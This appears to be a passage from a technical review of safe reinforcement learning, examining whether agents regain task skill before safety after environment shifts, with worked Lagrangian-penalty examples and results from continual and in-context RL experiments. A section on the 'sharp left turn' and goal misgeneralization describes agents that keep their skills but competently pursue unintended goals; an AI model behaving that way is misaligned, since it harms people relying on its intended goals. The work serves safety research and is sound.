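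These agents were not adapting to a shift, but the same problem would distort a recovery curve. If an agent can do little just after a shift, its violation rate starts low and may rise as it regains its abilities. Safety would then appear to get worse during recovery even if the agent's choices were improving. *BARC-Bench* (2026) separately counts safe completions, unsafe attempts and deferrals, where the agent stops and asks the user. Plotting all three over time would show whether a low violation rate comes from good choices or from inaction. Deferring may be the right choice just after a shift, but an agent that still defers on every task a month later has not regained its capability.

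A busy agent has the opposite problem, because each attempt is another chance to violate a constraint. Consider these figures for the warehouse robot:

| | Before the shift | First hour after | Tenth hour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted deliveries per hour | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Completed deliveries per hour | 90 | 4 | 80 |
| Violations per hour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Violations per 100 attempts | 1 | 5 | 2 |
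| Violations per 100 completed deliveries | 1.1 | 25 | 2.5 |

Safety per hour is unchanged at first and gets worse later, but safety per attempt gets five times worse at first and then mostly recovers. The hourly rate matters most to people who share the floor with the robot, while the rate per completed delivery suits a manager who has a fixed number of parcels to move. However, the rate per completed delivery also depends on capability. If success falls from 90% to 20%, it becomes 4.5 times as high even when the risk per attempt stays the same.

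The violation rate per attempt is usually the best measure for the safety lag, with the number of attempts reported beside it. An attempt should mean a whole task, not a single step. If the agent needs twice as many steps per task after the shift but commits the same number of violations per task, its violation rate per step halves even though it is no safer.

Both recovery curves also need the same unit of time. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) measures an agent's working life in completed tasks, because fast and slow models do different amounts of work in the same time. For a system that often fails, attempted tasks are a better unit, because the number of completed tasks almost stops rising when capability collapses.

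### Harm during the window

The number of cumulative excess violations measures the harm during the window more directly than the window's length, which is a poor guide to harm. This number is the sum, over all attempts, of the violation rate at each attempt minus the rate without the shift. With one attempt per episode, the example system has about 0.09 × 100 = 9 excess violations.

Eight of these nine occur before episode 220, when the violation rate falls to twice its old value. Less than one more occurs between then and episode 450, when the rate falls to 1.1 times its old value. The stricter criterion roughly doubles the measured recovery time but adds about a tenth to the harm counted.

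A system that recovers more slowly can still be safer. Suppose a second system's violation rate rises only from 1% to 2%, then falls back with a time constant of 400 episodes. It takes about 920 episodes to fall to 1.1 times its old rate, twice as long as the first system, but it has only four excess violations. If all violations are equally serious, the second system is preferable.

A fair comparison should not let later caution cancel earlier harm. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) uses positive cumulative violation, which adds up the expected cost above the limit in each episode and counts episodes below the limit as zero, so unusual care later can't offset early collisions. The measure needs expected costs or well-estimated rates. If it were applied to the outcomes of single episodes, where a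 violation either happens or doesn't, the total would grow even for a system whose violation rate never changed.

Violating safety limits can also improve early performance. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) plots cumulative violations beside regret, the accumulated shortfall in performance, for a simulated quadrotor. At first, two competing methods had less regret than the paper's own method while exceeding the safety budget. By the end, their regret was 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the paper's method. A comparison of early capability alone would have favoured the methods that exceeded the safety budget.

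### A protocol for measuring the lag

A fair test could proceed as follows.

1. Introduce one known shift at a recorded time, and allow no other shift until the end of the run.

2. Measure task success, inaction and violations in the same runs. In simulation, save copies of the system at set times and test each copy in thousands of episodes with learning switched off. This provides enough data for a violation curve without mixing early and late behaviour. Count the violations in the original runs too, because the copies do not show the harm that exploration causes during learning.

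3. Fix the criteria before the experiment. Use an equal share of the loss regained to compare speeds, and the permitted violation rate to decide when the system is safe enough. Then run simulated data with equal time constants and realistic sample sizes through the whole analysis. Any lag that appears there comes from the measurement.

4. Include a frozen control, which meets the same shift but cannot adapt. If its violation rate also falls, the conditions may have become easier, for example because the floor dried.

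5. Train another control from the start in the new conditions. If its violation rate settles at 3%, a return to 1% may be unrealistic for the adapting system. If it also learns the task before it learns to stay safe, the lag may be a general feature of learning rather than of adaptation. A further control without any shift, which Wibowo and colleagues also recommend, reveals changes that would have happened anyway. In Jiang and Colditz's experiment, agents opened unnecessary files in 32% of their first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, although nobody had introduced a shift.

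6. Use survival analysis so that runs without a recovery still count. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, does this for a robot arm that moves objects between bins. He censors timeouts, but gives an unrecoverable failure, such as an object lost outside the workspace, an infinite completion time.

For the last step, a useful summary is the restricted mean, which counts any recovery time longer than a chosen horizon as equal to the horizon, as the average in the Gridworld test does. Suppose capability recovers after 200 episodes in all ten runs, while safety recovers after 300 episodes in eight runs and never in two. With a horizon of 1,000 episodes, the restricted means are 200 and 440, a lag of 240. With a horizon of 2,000, the lag is 440. The difference in medians is 100 in both cases, but it doesn't reflect the two runs that never became safe again. The plan therefore has to specify the horizon,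 and the share of runs that never recovered should be reported with the lag.

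## Why might safety recover more slowly?

If a fair test still shows that a system regains its skill before it returns to its safety limits, the next step is to find the cause. There are several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Violations are rare

A learning system improves by comparing actions that worked with actions that didn't. The warehouse robot gets some reward on almost every trip, but it may commit too few violations to learn much from them. If it updates its policy after every 100 deliveries and one delivery in ten involves a violation, each update draws on about ten violations. If only one delivery in a thousand does, about nine in ten updates include none.

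Violations are often common just after a shift, so rarity should slow the end of safety's recovery rather than its start, leaving a long tail of occasional violations. More frequent penalties, such as a small one for every close approach to a person, should shorten that tail. If they don't, rarity is probably not the cause.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, give some evidence on why safety might recover more slowly. They trained simulated robots on recorded data and then let them continue learning by trial and error. Most of the recorded actions had no cost, so the cost critic, the network that estimates future cost, learned to predict very little cost for familiar actions. The training method's bias against unfamiliar actions distorted the estimates further.

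The researchers then retrained the critics on the same recordings without that bias, and compared each critic's ranking of situations with what followed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the cost and reward critics both reached 0.83 in the BallCircle task. In the CarRun task, the reward critic again reached 0.83, but the cost critic reached only 0.49. Cost was therefore harder to learn than reward in one of the two tasks, which is weak support for the idea.

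### The objective omits the constraint

Some systems adapt by optimising a quantity that doesn't include safety, as when a real robot arm adapts on reward alone. Safety then recovers only as far as the task requires. A robot rewarded per parcel will relearn how to avoid shelves, because crashes delay parcels. But its reward doesn't teach it how far to stay from people, and passing close to them may even save time. Further training can also erase old safe behaviour, since networks often lose some earlier abilities when they start training on new data (the "stability gap").

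An experimenter can test this explanation by adding a penalty for safety violations to the objective and changing nothing else. If violations fall no faster than before, the missing penalty did not slow safety's recovery.

### The cost estimate is out of date

A system may have an objective that penalizes harm and still misjudge how much harm its actions will cause. A robot that estimates its braking distance from experience on dry concrete will brake too late on the soapy floor. A shield, which replaces actions it classes as unsafe, will not make the robot brake sooner if it relies on the same estimate.

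*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* distinguishes an outdated cost estimate from a second problem, in which the system has the right new limits but too little time to adjust its behavior to them. If the estimate is outdated, predicted cost should stay within budget while measured cost exceeds it, and updating the estimate alone should reduce violations. If the predictions were accurate throughout the lag, the estimate did not cause it.

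Outdated estimates can also hold back capability. In BallCircle, Chen and colleagues' uncorrected critic assigned high costs to unfamiliar actions, so the robot kept to familiar ones. After 100 updates of live training, it had a cost of zero and a reward of 55. With the corrected critics and the same rule for adjusting the cost penalty, the reward was 580 and the cost was 19.2, under the limit of 20. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses the more dangerous error of estimating costs too low by adding a term to the cost used to adjust the penalty.

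### Exploration causes violations

A robot can only learn how well it brakes on a soapy floor by braking on one. Exploration hurts capability as well as safety, but braking at the wrong point can injure someone, whereas taking a poor route only wastes a minute.

If exploration is the cause, copies of the system that run with learning and exploration switched off should commit fewer violations than the system at the same stage. If the copies are just as unsafe, the problem is in the policy. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with exploration being the cause, since their corrected critics encouraged exploration and cost sometimes spiked early in live training before it came down.

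Among the comparison agents, which learned each task from scratch, neither safety nor capability always came first. The cost limit was 20 in every task.

| Task | Reward and cost after a fifth of training | Reward and cost at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 171 and 88.9 | 242 and 10.9 |
| BallRun | 1,056 and 75.4 | 315 and 5.6 |
| CarRun | 337 and 74.3 | 294 and 7.2 |
| CarCircle | 49 and 16.4 | 115 and 12.7 |
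| HalfCheetah | 39 and 0.0 | 1,074 and 28.8 |

In the top three tasks, the agents were already earning most of their final reward, or more, when their cost was about four times the limit. In BallRun and CarRun, reward later fell along with cost, probably because the agents had earned some of it by exceeding the limit. In CarCircle, the agent's cost was within the limit before its reward reached half its final level. The HalfCheetah agent stayed within the limit while it could barely run and exceeded it once it ran well. These agents were learning for the first time, not adapting to a shift, and two readings per task give only a rough idea of whether capability or safety came first.

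### A penalty that rises too late

Many safe-learning methods turn the constrained problem into a single objective:

reward − λ(cost − budget)

The weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, sets how much reward the system should give up to avoid a unit of cost. If λ is too low, the system breaks its budget, and if λ is too high, it is needlessly cautious. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the success of these methods depends crucially on this choice. Most implementations adjust λ automatically during training:

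λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − budget))

where η is the step size. When cost is over budget, λ rises and the next policy update gives more weight to safety.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) pointed out that this rule is what control engineers call integral control, which responds to accumulated error. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excess cost so far, so the penalty can't rise until the system has gone over budget.

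Suppose λ has settled at 0.5, and a shift makes 2.5 the right value. While λ is below 2.5, the system exceeds its budget by 2(2.5 − λ) per update, and each update raises λ by η = 0.05 times that excess. The excess is 4 at first, so λ rises by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the gap between λ and 2.5 shrinks from 2 to 1.8. Every later update also closes 10% of the remaining gap.

| Updates since the shift | λ | Current excess cost | Total excess so far |
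|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 2.36 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.39 | 26.1 |
| 22 | 2.30 | 0.39 | 36.1 |
| 44 | 2.48 | 0.04 | 39.6 |

Removing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates, and the excess cost eventually adds up to 4/0.1 = 40. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses λ as a running sum of violations multiplied by the step size, which gives a quicker way to get this total. Raising λ by 2 with a step size of 0.05 requires 2/0.05 = 40 units of excess cost, however cost responds to λ along the way.

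Doubling η would halve the total to 20 and remove 90% of the gap in 11 updates. But the example assumes that the policy responds to each new λ at once, while real policies take time. λ keeps rising as long as cost exceeds the budget, so when cost has fallen to the budget, λ is too high and cost keeps falling. λ then declines until cost has climbed back to the budget, by which point λ is too low, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they tried. They add that the method's convergence proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so many unsafe updates may pass before the penalty takes full effect.

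### When a slow penalty delays capability instead

A slow multiplier λ delays safety only if the shift raises the value λ needs to reach. If the right value instead falls from 2.5 to 0.5, the system stays too cautious until λ comes down, so capability recovers late. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes how a multiplier that rises too little lets the system ignore the constraint, while one that falls too slowly enforces it beyond the required level.

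The rule can also raise λ faster than it lowers it, because cost can go far over budget but can't go below zero. In one update, λ can fall by at most η times the budget. With a budget of 1 and η at 0.05, λ takes at least 40 updates to fall from 2.5 to 0.5. A strict budget can therefore make capability recover more slowly than safety.

Chen and colleagues found an extreme mismatch in BallCircle. One method of training on recordings ended with λ at about 1,500, but live training needed only about 0.65. With a budget of 20 and the step size from the example, λ would take about 1,500 updates to fall that far, even if cost stayed at zero.

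Designers can swap the roles of reward and cost. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) minimises a cost, such as the force a robot uses, while requiring a minimum level of task success. There λ multiplies the reward, so if λ rose too slowly, task success would take longer to recover.

These cases suggest a way to test whether a slow λ causes the lag. If it does, setting λ to its new correct value at the moment of the shift should remove the lag, and a shift that lowers the correct value should reverse it. If the lag remains when λ is correct, it needs another explanation. Chen and colleagues ran a related comparison at the start of live training. Cost stayed under control when λ started at a good value, while starting λ at zero led to significant violations and slower learning.

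### Penalties that react faster

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the rule, which turned it into a PID controller (for "proportional, integral, derivative"), a standard tool of control engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D)

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the accumulated excess, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. Each constant K sets the strength of one term, and K_I has the same role as η. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately, and the derivative term can respond to rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

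The researchers tested this rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots pursue goals in an arena full of hazards. They recorded the reward and summed the cost above the limit over all of training. In four environments, the proportional term reduced that sum across a wide range of K_I values. The derivative term removed overshoot in the example they show. A large K_I on its own also stopped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

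In the worked example, neither new term would lower the total excess of 40 units. Once cost is steady and back on budget, Δ and D are both zero, so the accumulated term must supply all of λ, which still takes 40 units of excess at the same η. This total is net, so time under budget counts as negative. A system that swings above and below its budget can have much more than 40 units of actual excess, which the new terms reduce by damping the swings. Lowering the net total requires a larger η, which damping makes easier to use, or a rule that doesn't rely on accumulation.

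Later research has followed both routes. Sohrabi and colleagues found that popular optimisation methods with momentum fail to stop the oscillations, while a controller with proportional and integral terms does. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that such control is equivalent to an older method whose convergence is well understood, which gives it a theoretical basis it had lacked. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control has the practical drawback of adding more settings to tune.

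Zhang and colleagues added a running estimate of the disturbances that affect cost. In the CarPush task, with PPO as the learning algorithm, the agent was over the limit for 68% of training with the plain rule, 62% with PID and 42% with their method. The gain was much smaller in a racing-car task with another algorithm, TD3, where the shares were 75%, 73% and 71%. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each situation its own multiplier and adds immediate feedback to make up for the delay.

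*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates λ afresh from each batch of experience instead of accumulating it. The penalty can also start before average cost reaches the budget. For a simulated four-legged robot, the share of updates over budget fell from 38.7% with the plain rule to 6.7%, with almost the same final reward (3,200 against 3,206). On average, λ moved more than 11 times as far per update. The early start explains only part of the improvement, since a variant tuned to begin penalising at about half the budget was still over budget in 24.8% of updates.

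This is good evidence that a penalty that adjusts slowly causes violations, and that a faster one can prevent many of them with little loss of reward. But the environments in these experiments did not change. λ had to keep up with the policy's own learning, and nobody measured how long safety and capability took to recover after a shift.

### Reasons for safety to recover first

The simplest way to become safe again is often to slow down. The warehouse robot already starts to brake from half a metre away. At 1.2 metres per second instead of 1.5, it can stop on soap in just under that distance, without learning anything new about braking. Its trips take about a quarter longer until it learns to drive safely on soap at higher speeds, so safety recovers before capability.

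Slowing down only restores safety if the robot notices the change and can slow down safely. A car that brakes sharply while merging onto a motorway may cause an accident. If caution is restoring safety, speed or the number of attempts should drop at the same time as violations, and if violations persist after the system has slowed down, caution was not enough.

Hard limits enforced by a separate component don't need to be relearned when the environment changes. In the motorway-merging test in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, an agent without limits committed 165 violations on average under strongly changing traffic. Fixed limits cut that by 97%, to 4.8, and limits that adapted to the traffic cut it to 1.6. But reward also fell, from 178 without limits to 119 with fixed limits and 110 with adaptive ones. The adaptive limits had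 an unrealistic advantage, because they took the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator and didn't have to detect changes.

Limits are most likely to still apply after a shift if they don't depend on what changed. A speed cap is the same on a soapy floor as on concrete, but a rule about where to start braking has to change with the surface. An office agent that may not authorise payments still may not do so after its files move. The lag should be close to zero for constraints like these, but it may be longer because the behaviour needed to respect a limit can change even when the limit doesn't. For example, after a robot's joints lose friction, a command that used to be safe may swing its arm past a joint limit.

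The pace of change also matters. Tomashevskiy expects temporary violations when the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment of online learning in which a system can avoid violations altogether if the constraints change slowly. If the lag stayed the same size however gradually the environment changed, it would be hard to attribute to the agent failing to keep up.

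### Do capabilities generalise further than goals?

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a more general argument for expecting safety to suffer most. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. He argued that false beliefs and bad plans lead to failure in any domain, so a system is under constant pressure to correct them, but nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its designers had in mind. For example, a warehouse robot that misjudges friction will miss deliveries, which reveals the mistake, but passing too close to people doesn't count against it unless somebody records near misses.

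Small-scale experiments have produced the pattern he describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded for opening boxes with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it skilfully collected far more than it could use.

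*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of how the world works usually makes an agent more competent, but an agent with the wrong goal then pursues that goal more effectively. During adaptation, such an agent would do more harm as its skill returned. This prediction would be wrong if safety regularly recovered alongside skill in systems that got no feedback about safety.

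Critics have questioned both the argument and whether it applies to ordinary changes. Soares drew an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. Quintin Pope replied in a 2023 essay that human abilities grew suddenly because people began to pass on what they learned in their lifetimes, when most of that knowledge had previously been lost. AI developers already preserve what their systems learn, so he saw no reason to expect the same jump in AI abilities.

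Goal misgeneralisation also has causes that designers can address. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), it requires training conditions that are too uniform, or a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. More varied training would help with both. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has the agent learn several hypotheses about what its reward depends on.

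*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a case as goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the abilities it would need to achieve the intended goal. This definition excludes cases in which those abilities fail, so a collection of examples that meet it can't show that goals fail more often than abilities do.

Langosco and colleagues' illustration counts against the argument for some safety constraints. They describe an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but goes to the wrong place. Avoiding obstacles is a safety behaviour in a warehouse, and the agent presumably keeps doing it because it can't get anywhere otherwise. The argument is strongest for constraints that the task doesn't reward, such as keeping a polite distance or asking before making a payment.

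### Slow recovery and no recovery

These experiments on goals tested agents that had stopped learning, so they show that a goal can fail to carry over, but not that it would recover slowly with more training. If nothing in the new conditions penalises the loss of safety, there is no reason to expect safety to recover, however long training continues. For example, nothing would train the key-collecting agent to stop collecting surplus keys unless they began to reduce its reward.

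Missing feedback can even make an adapting system less safe. Suppose spray fogs the camera that counts the warehouse robot's near misses, so the recorded cost drops to zero. The rule for λ then lowers the penalty, just as it would if the robot had stopped having near misses. With a budget of 1, η at 0.05 and λ at 0.5, the penalty disappears after ten updates. The robot then has no reason to avoid near misses, although its safety record shows none.

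To tell a slow recovery from an absent one, researchers can add or repair the safety feedback partway through a run while a second group continues without it. This is more informative than waiting longer. If violations decrease only in the group with feedback, the system was able to recover but had nothing to learn from. If they decrease in neither group, the cause may be an outdated cost estimate, a λ that is still too low, or a budget that no policy can meet in the new conditions.

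## What happens to safety in simulated agents when conditions change?

Coursey and colleagues changed simulated robots' bodies or tasks partway through training and recorded both reward and cost. In the first of their three environments, a two-legged "cheetah" earns reward for running fast but has the speed limit described earlier, about 3.2 metres per second. It trains in eight stages of a million steps each, starting with both legs, then losing its back leg, then regaining it, and so on. In some later stages it loses its front leg instead. In the second environment, a four-legged "ant" with a limit of 2.6222 metres per second loses both front legs or both back legs on the same schedule.

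The third environment has a robot arm that learns to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer. It spends two million steps on each task and then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug on its side.

The speed limits and the mug rule stayed the same throughout. The agents also had information about when each change happened. A deployed robot would have to detect the change first, which could lengthen its adaptation window.

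### The eight methods

The researchers trained agents with eight methods, using five random seeds for each. Plain PPO maximises reward and ignores cost. CPO ("constrained policy optimization") looks for the update that promises the most reward while keeping predicted cost within budget:

J_C + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here J_C is the current policy's expected cost, A_C is the extra cost expected from the new policy's actions, and d is the budget, which was 25 per episode. CPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. It estimates costs from recent experience, so after a change it can respond only once it has tried the new conditions, and it may then need several updates to correct itself. It recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at each update, so a slowly rising λ can't explain its violations.

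Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to stop a network from losing old skills. At the end of each task, it saves the network's weights, θ*, and estimates the importance F of each one from how strongly that weight affects the probabilities of the agent's actions. During later tasks, it adds a penalty for moving important weights:

loss = loss on the current task + (k/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant k sets how strongly the method protects old skills. EWC doesn't account for cost, so Coursey and colleagues developed Safe EWC, which replaces the reward r with r − 5C, where C is the cost. A cheetah running at 4 metres per second would earn about 4 per step without this penalty but about −1 with it, so it earns more by running just under the speed limit.

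PPO-Lag adjusts a penalty λ with the plain rule, and CPPO-PID adjusts it with PID control. Experience replay mixes stored experience from earlier tasks into each update. CF-EWC, the researchers' other new method, is a version of EWC that gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe actions, so the network can forget unsafe habits.

### Reward and cost

The rewards below are averages over the last 20 episodes of each task. The costs are totals over training, averaged over the visits to each task. Experience replay ran out of memory in the ant and arm environments.

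| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 667 | – | – | – | – |
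| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

On the cheetah, CPO's reward was about a quarter lower than PPO's, but its cost was 93% lower. Safe EWC did slightly better than CPO on both measures, but the standard deviation of its cost was 452, larger than the cost itself, so this comparison is weak. The difference is much clearer on the ant, where Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost and almost the same reward.

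On the undamaged cheetah, Safe EWC earned more reward than CPO (2,450 against 2,076) at about half the cost (433 against 832), so it didn't keep its cost low just by running slowly, as experience replay did. Without the front leg, though, its average cost was 359, compared with 39 for CPO. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment with the opposite result for the missing front leg, where Safe EWC's cost was 17 and CPO's was 630. The two experiments used different settings and only five seeds each, so rankings on a single type of damage are unreliable.

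The cost totals are also hard to turn into violation rates. With both legs, PPO ended with a reward of 3,892 per episode. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the reward per step is roughly the speed, so PPO must have averaged at least 3.9 metres per second, well over the limit. Yet its total cost was only about 20,000 per million steps, which would mean violations in 2% of steps. The totals are probably sums of logged averages, not counts of every violation, but we can still use them to rank the methods.

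In the arm environment, CPO succeeded 85% of the time and Safe EWC only 14%. The size of Safe EWC's penalty may explain the gap. The 2025 experiment set the penalty factor to 5, the highest reward divided by the highest cost, so that reward and cost would have equal weight for a robot with a speed limit. With the same factor, a mug on its side reduces the arm's reward by 450 at every step, which could easily outweigh any reward from the task.

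The budget of 25 raises a similar problem. The researchers chose it partly because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable, but it limits the total cost over an episode, so a fallen mug uses it up in one step. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost but almost never completed a task.

CF-EWC had nearly the same costs as ordinary EWC, so letting the network forget unsafe habits did not make it safe. The researchers also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss. On the cheetah, the results matched those of ordinary EWC to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but it probably had no effect, because a cost the agent has already incurred is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to the loss doesn't change how training adjusts the weights.

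### Violations at the start of each task

Violations rose at the start of new tasks for all the methods, even though the constraints had not changed. Safe EWC generally had fewer violations than CPO at these points, and its violations tended to decrease over training.

The clearest example is the arm, where CPO's cost spiked when it first moved from the tap to the button. CPO then learned to push the button and went on to the drawer and the tap again, but its cost spiked again when it returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes.

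Another possible explanation is that the agent forgot nothing, but its old behaviour became unsafe in the new conditions, like the warehouse robot's braking on the soapy floor. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in simulated diabetes treatment. Policies that had met their safety constraints in training often violated them on new patients, even though they had not been trained on another task in between that could have made them forget.

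This second explanation fits CPO's first spike better. The agent had never pushed the button before, so it can't have forgotten how to do so safely. It had learned to move around the mug to reach the tap, and the same movements may have knocked the mug over on the way to the button.

The second spike looks more like forgetting. The task was the same as on the first visit, so a copy of the network from the end of that visit should have been about as safe on the second. If the network was safe by the end of the first visit, either the training between visits made it less safe or the agent had merely started to explore more.

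Even so, "forgetting the constraint" is misleading, because CPO receives the cost and the budget at every update. The network can lose only the behaviour that satisfied the constraint. It may have lost some skill too, since CPO's success rate on the button task was on average 24 percentage points lower when that task returned, though this varied widely between runs.

Safe EWC had no such spike, but that is weak evidence that it retained safe behavior. It succeeded at the button task only 39% of the time, compared with 100% for CPO, and its total cost on that task was about five times CPO's.

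### How to tell forgetting from changed conditions

Three tests would help to separate the explanations. All of them measure violations while learning is switched off.

| Test | If training erased safe behaviour | If old behaviour became unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Put the agent in the new conditions before it trains there | Violations stay low until training starts | Violations rise at once |
| After it has adapted, put it back in the old conditions | It commits more violations than it used to | It is as safe as before |
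| When a task returns, compare the agent with a copy from the end of the first visit | The copy is safer | Both are equally safe |

Both explanations can be true of the same agent. For example, it might violate the constraint immediately in the new conditions and later violate it in the old ones too.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) ran the second test in two small grid worlds, one of them a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They trained an agent to be safe on one task, adapted it to another and then checked whether it was still safe on the first. Agents adapted with EWC and similar methods lost their safe behaviour. A strong enough reward for the new task can outweigh EWC's penalty for changing important weights.

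The researchers' method avoided this by calculating a range for each weight within which the agent provably chooses safe actions on the first task. Later training then kept the weights within those ranges. Agents can therefore forget how to be safe, and a firm limit on the weights can prevent it. But the proof covers only the first task, so it does not protect against old behaviour that is unsafe in the new task.

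The 2025 cheetah experiment gives some indirect evidence. Safe EWC at first had higher costs than CPO on the undamaged cheetah, but by the fourth visit it had fewer violations. The conditions were the same on every visit, so Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC helps the agent remember safe behaviour. Further learning on each visit could also explain part of the improvement.

### Which recovered first?

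Coursey and colleagues report final rewards, total costs and how much reward the agents lost between visits to a task. They plot reward and cost throughout training but don't calculate when each returned to a stated level after a change, so they don't measure whether safety recovered more slowly than reward.

The cheetah and ant tasks also bias any such comparison towards safety, because a robot that has forgotten how to run can't break a speed limit. In the 2025 experiment, the ants trained with EWC and Safe EWC were too slow to break the limit often during the first four to five million steps.

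The arm can have the opposite problem, since clumsy movements may knock over the mug. On the button task, PPO succeeded every time at a total cost of 4,296, about half of CPO's 8,388, although it wasn't trained to reduce cost. Both figures varied a lot between runs, but learning the task seems to have been enough to protect the mug. It clearly wasn't enough on the tap task, where PPO's cost was almost 290,000, compared with 106,000 for CPO. The safety lag could therefore differ between tasks even within one environment.

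The missing recovery times would be fairly easy to obtain, because the code is public and one cheetah run takes four to six hours. Rerunning all eight methods with five seeds each would take 160 to 240 hours if the runs were done one after another. Each run contains seven changes, so this would give 35 pairs of recovery times per method.

### Agents that learn from their own history

In-context reinforcement learning agents adapt by using a record of their earlier attempts as input, while their weights stay fixed. Recent experiments with these agents plot reward and cost for every episode of the same runs, which makes it easier to see how the two change together.

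Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that had to find a goal without being able to see it or the obstacles around it. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in the tests. The researchers also tested the simulated cheetah and ant with unfamiliar speed limits. With their own method, SCARED, reward rose as safety violations fell over successive episodes in every environment.

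A second method, Safe AD, trains a network to imitate the learning history of another algorithm. When its agents steered simulated robots toward hidden goals, they earned more reward over time, but their penalties for unsafe behavior did not fall. With the simulated ant, they earned less reward over time and their penalties rose.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, improved Safe AD's results by having it imitate a different teacher. In the hidden-goal tasks, reward now rose while cost fell. On the cheetah and ant, cost dropped sharply after the first episode, but reward also dropped on the cheetah.

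The teacher's strategy suggests why. It can't see the speed limit, so it speeds up every 25 steps until it receives a cost signal, then returns to the last speed that didn't trigger one. It has to break the limit once to find it, but can then restore safety by slowing down. An agent that imitates this strategy should commit most of its violations early and give up some reward to stop them.

In the ant environment, Safe AD's violation rate fell in the second episode but then rose again, so a recovery time based on the first good episode would have been too short. A-Lag reduced this problem by adding a penalty λ to actions with a high predicted cost and adjusting it after every episode. λ starts at zero, so it offers no protection during the first episode. The average λ peaked within three episodes in the cheetah, ant and navigation environments, but took about ten in a grid world.

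On the ant, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for Safe AD, and ended with 18% less reward. But its average excess in those episodes was about 12, compared with 6 for Safe AD. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was therefore about 2.2 for both. A-Lag looks safer if every episode over budget counts equally, but not if harm grows with the size of the excess.

In these tests, each agent starts a new task with an empty history, and the task then stays the same. A change partway through would be harder, because the history would contain outdated experience. For example, if the speed limit fell after the fifth episode, the agent would still have a record of running safely at a speed that was now too high. This change would be a simple test of whether safety takes longer to recover than reward.

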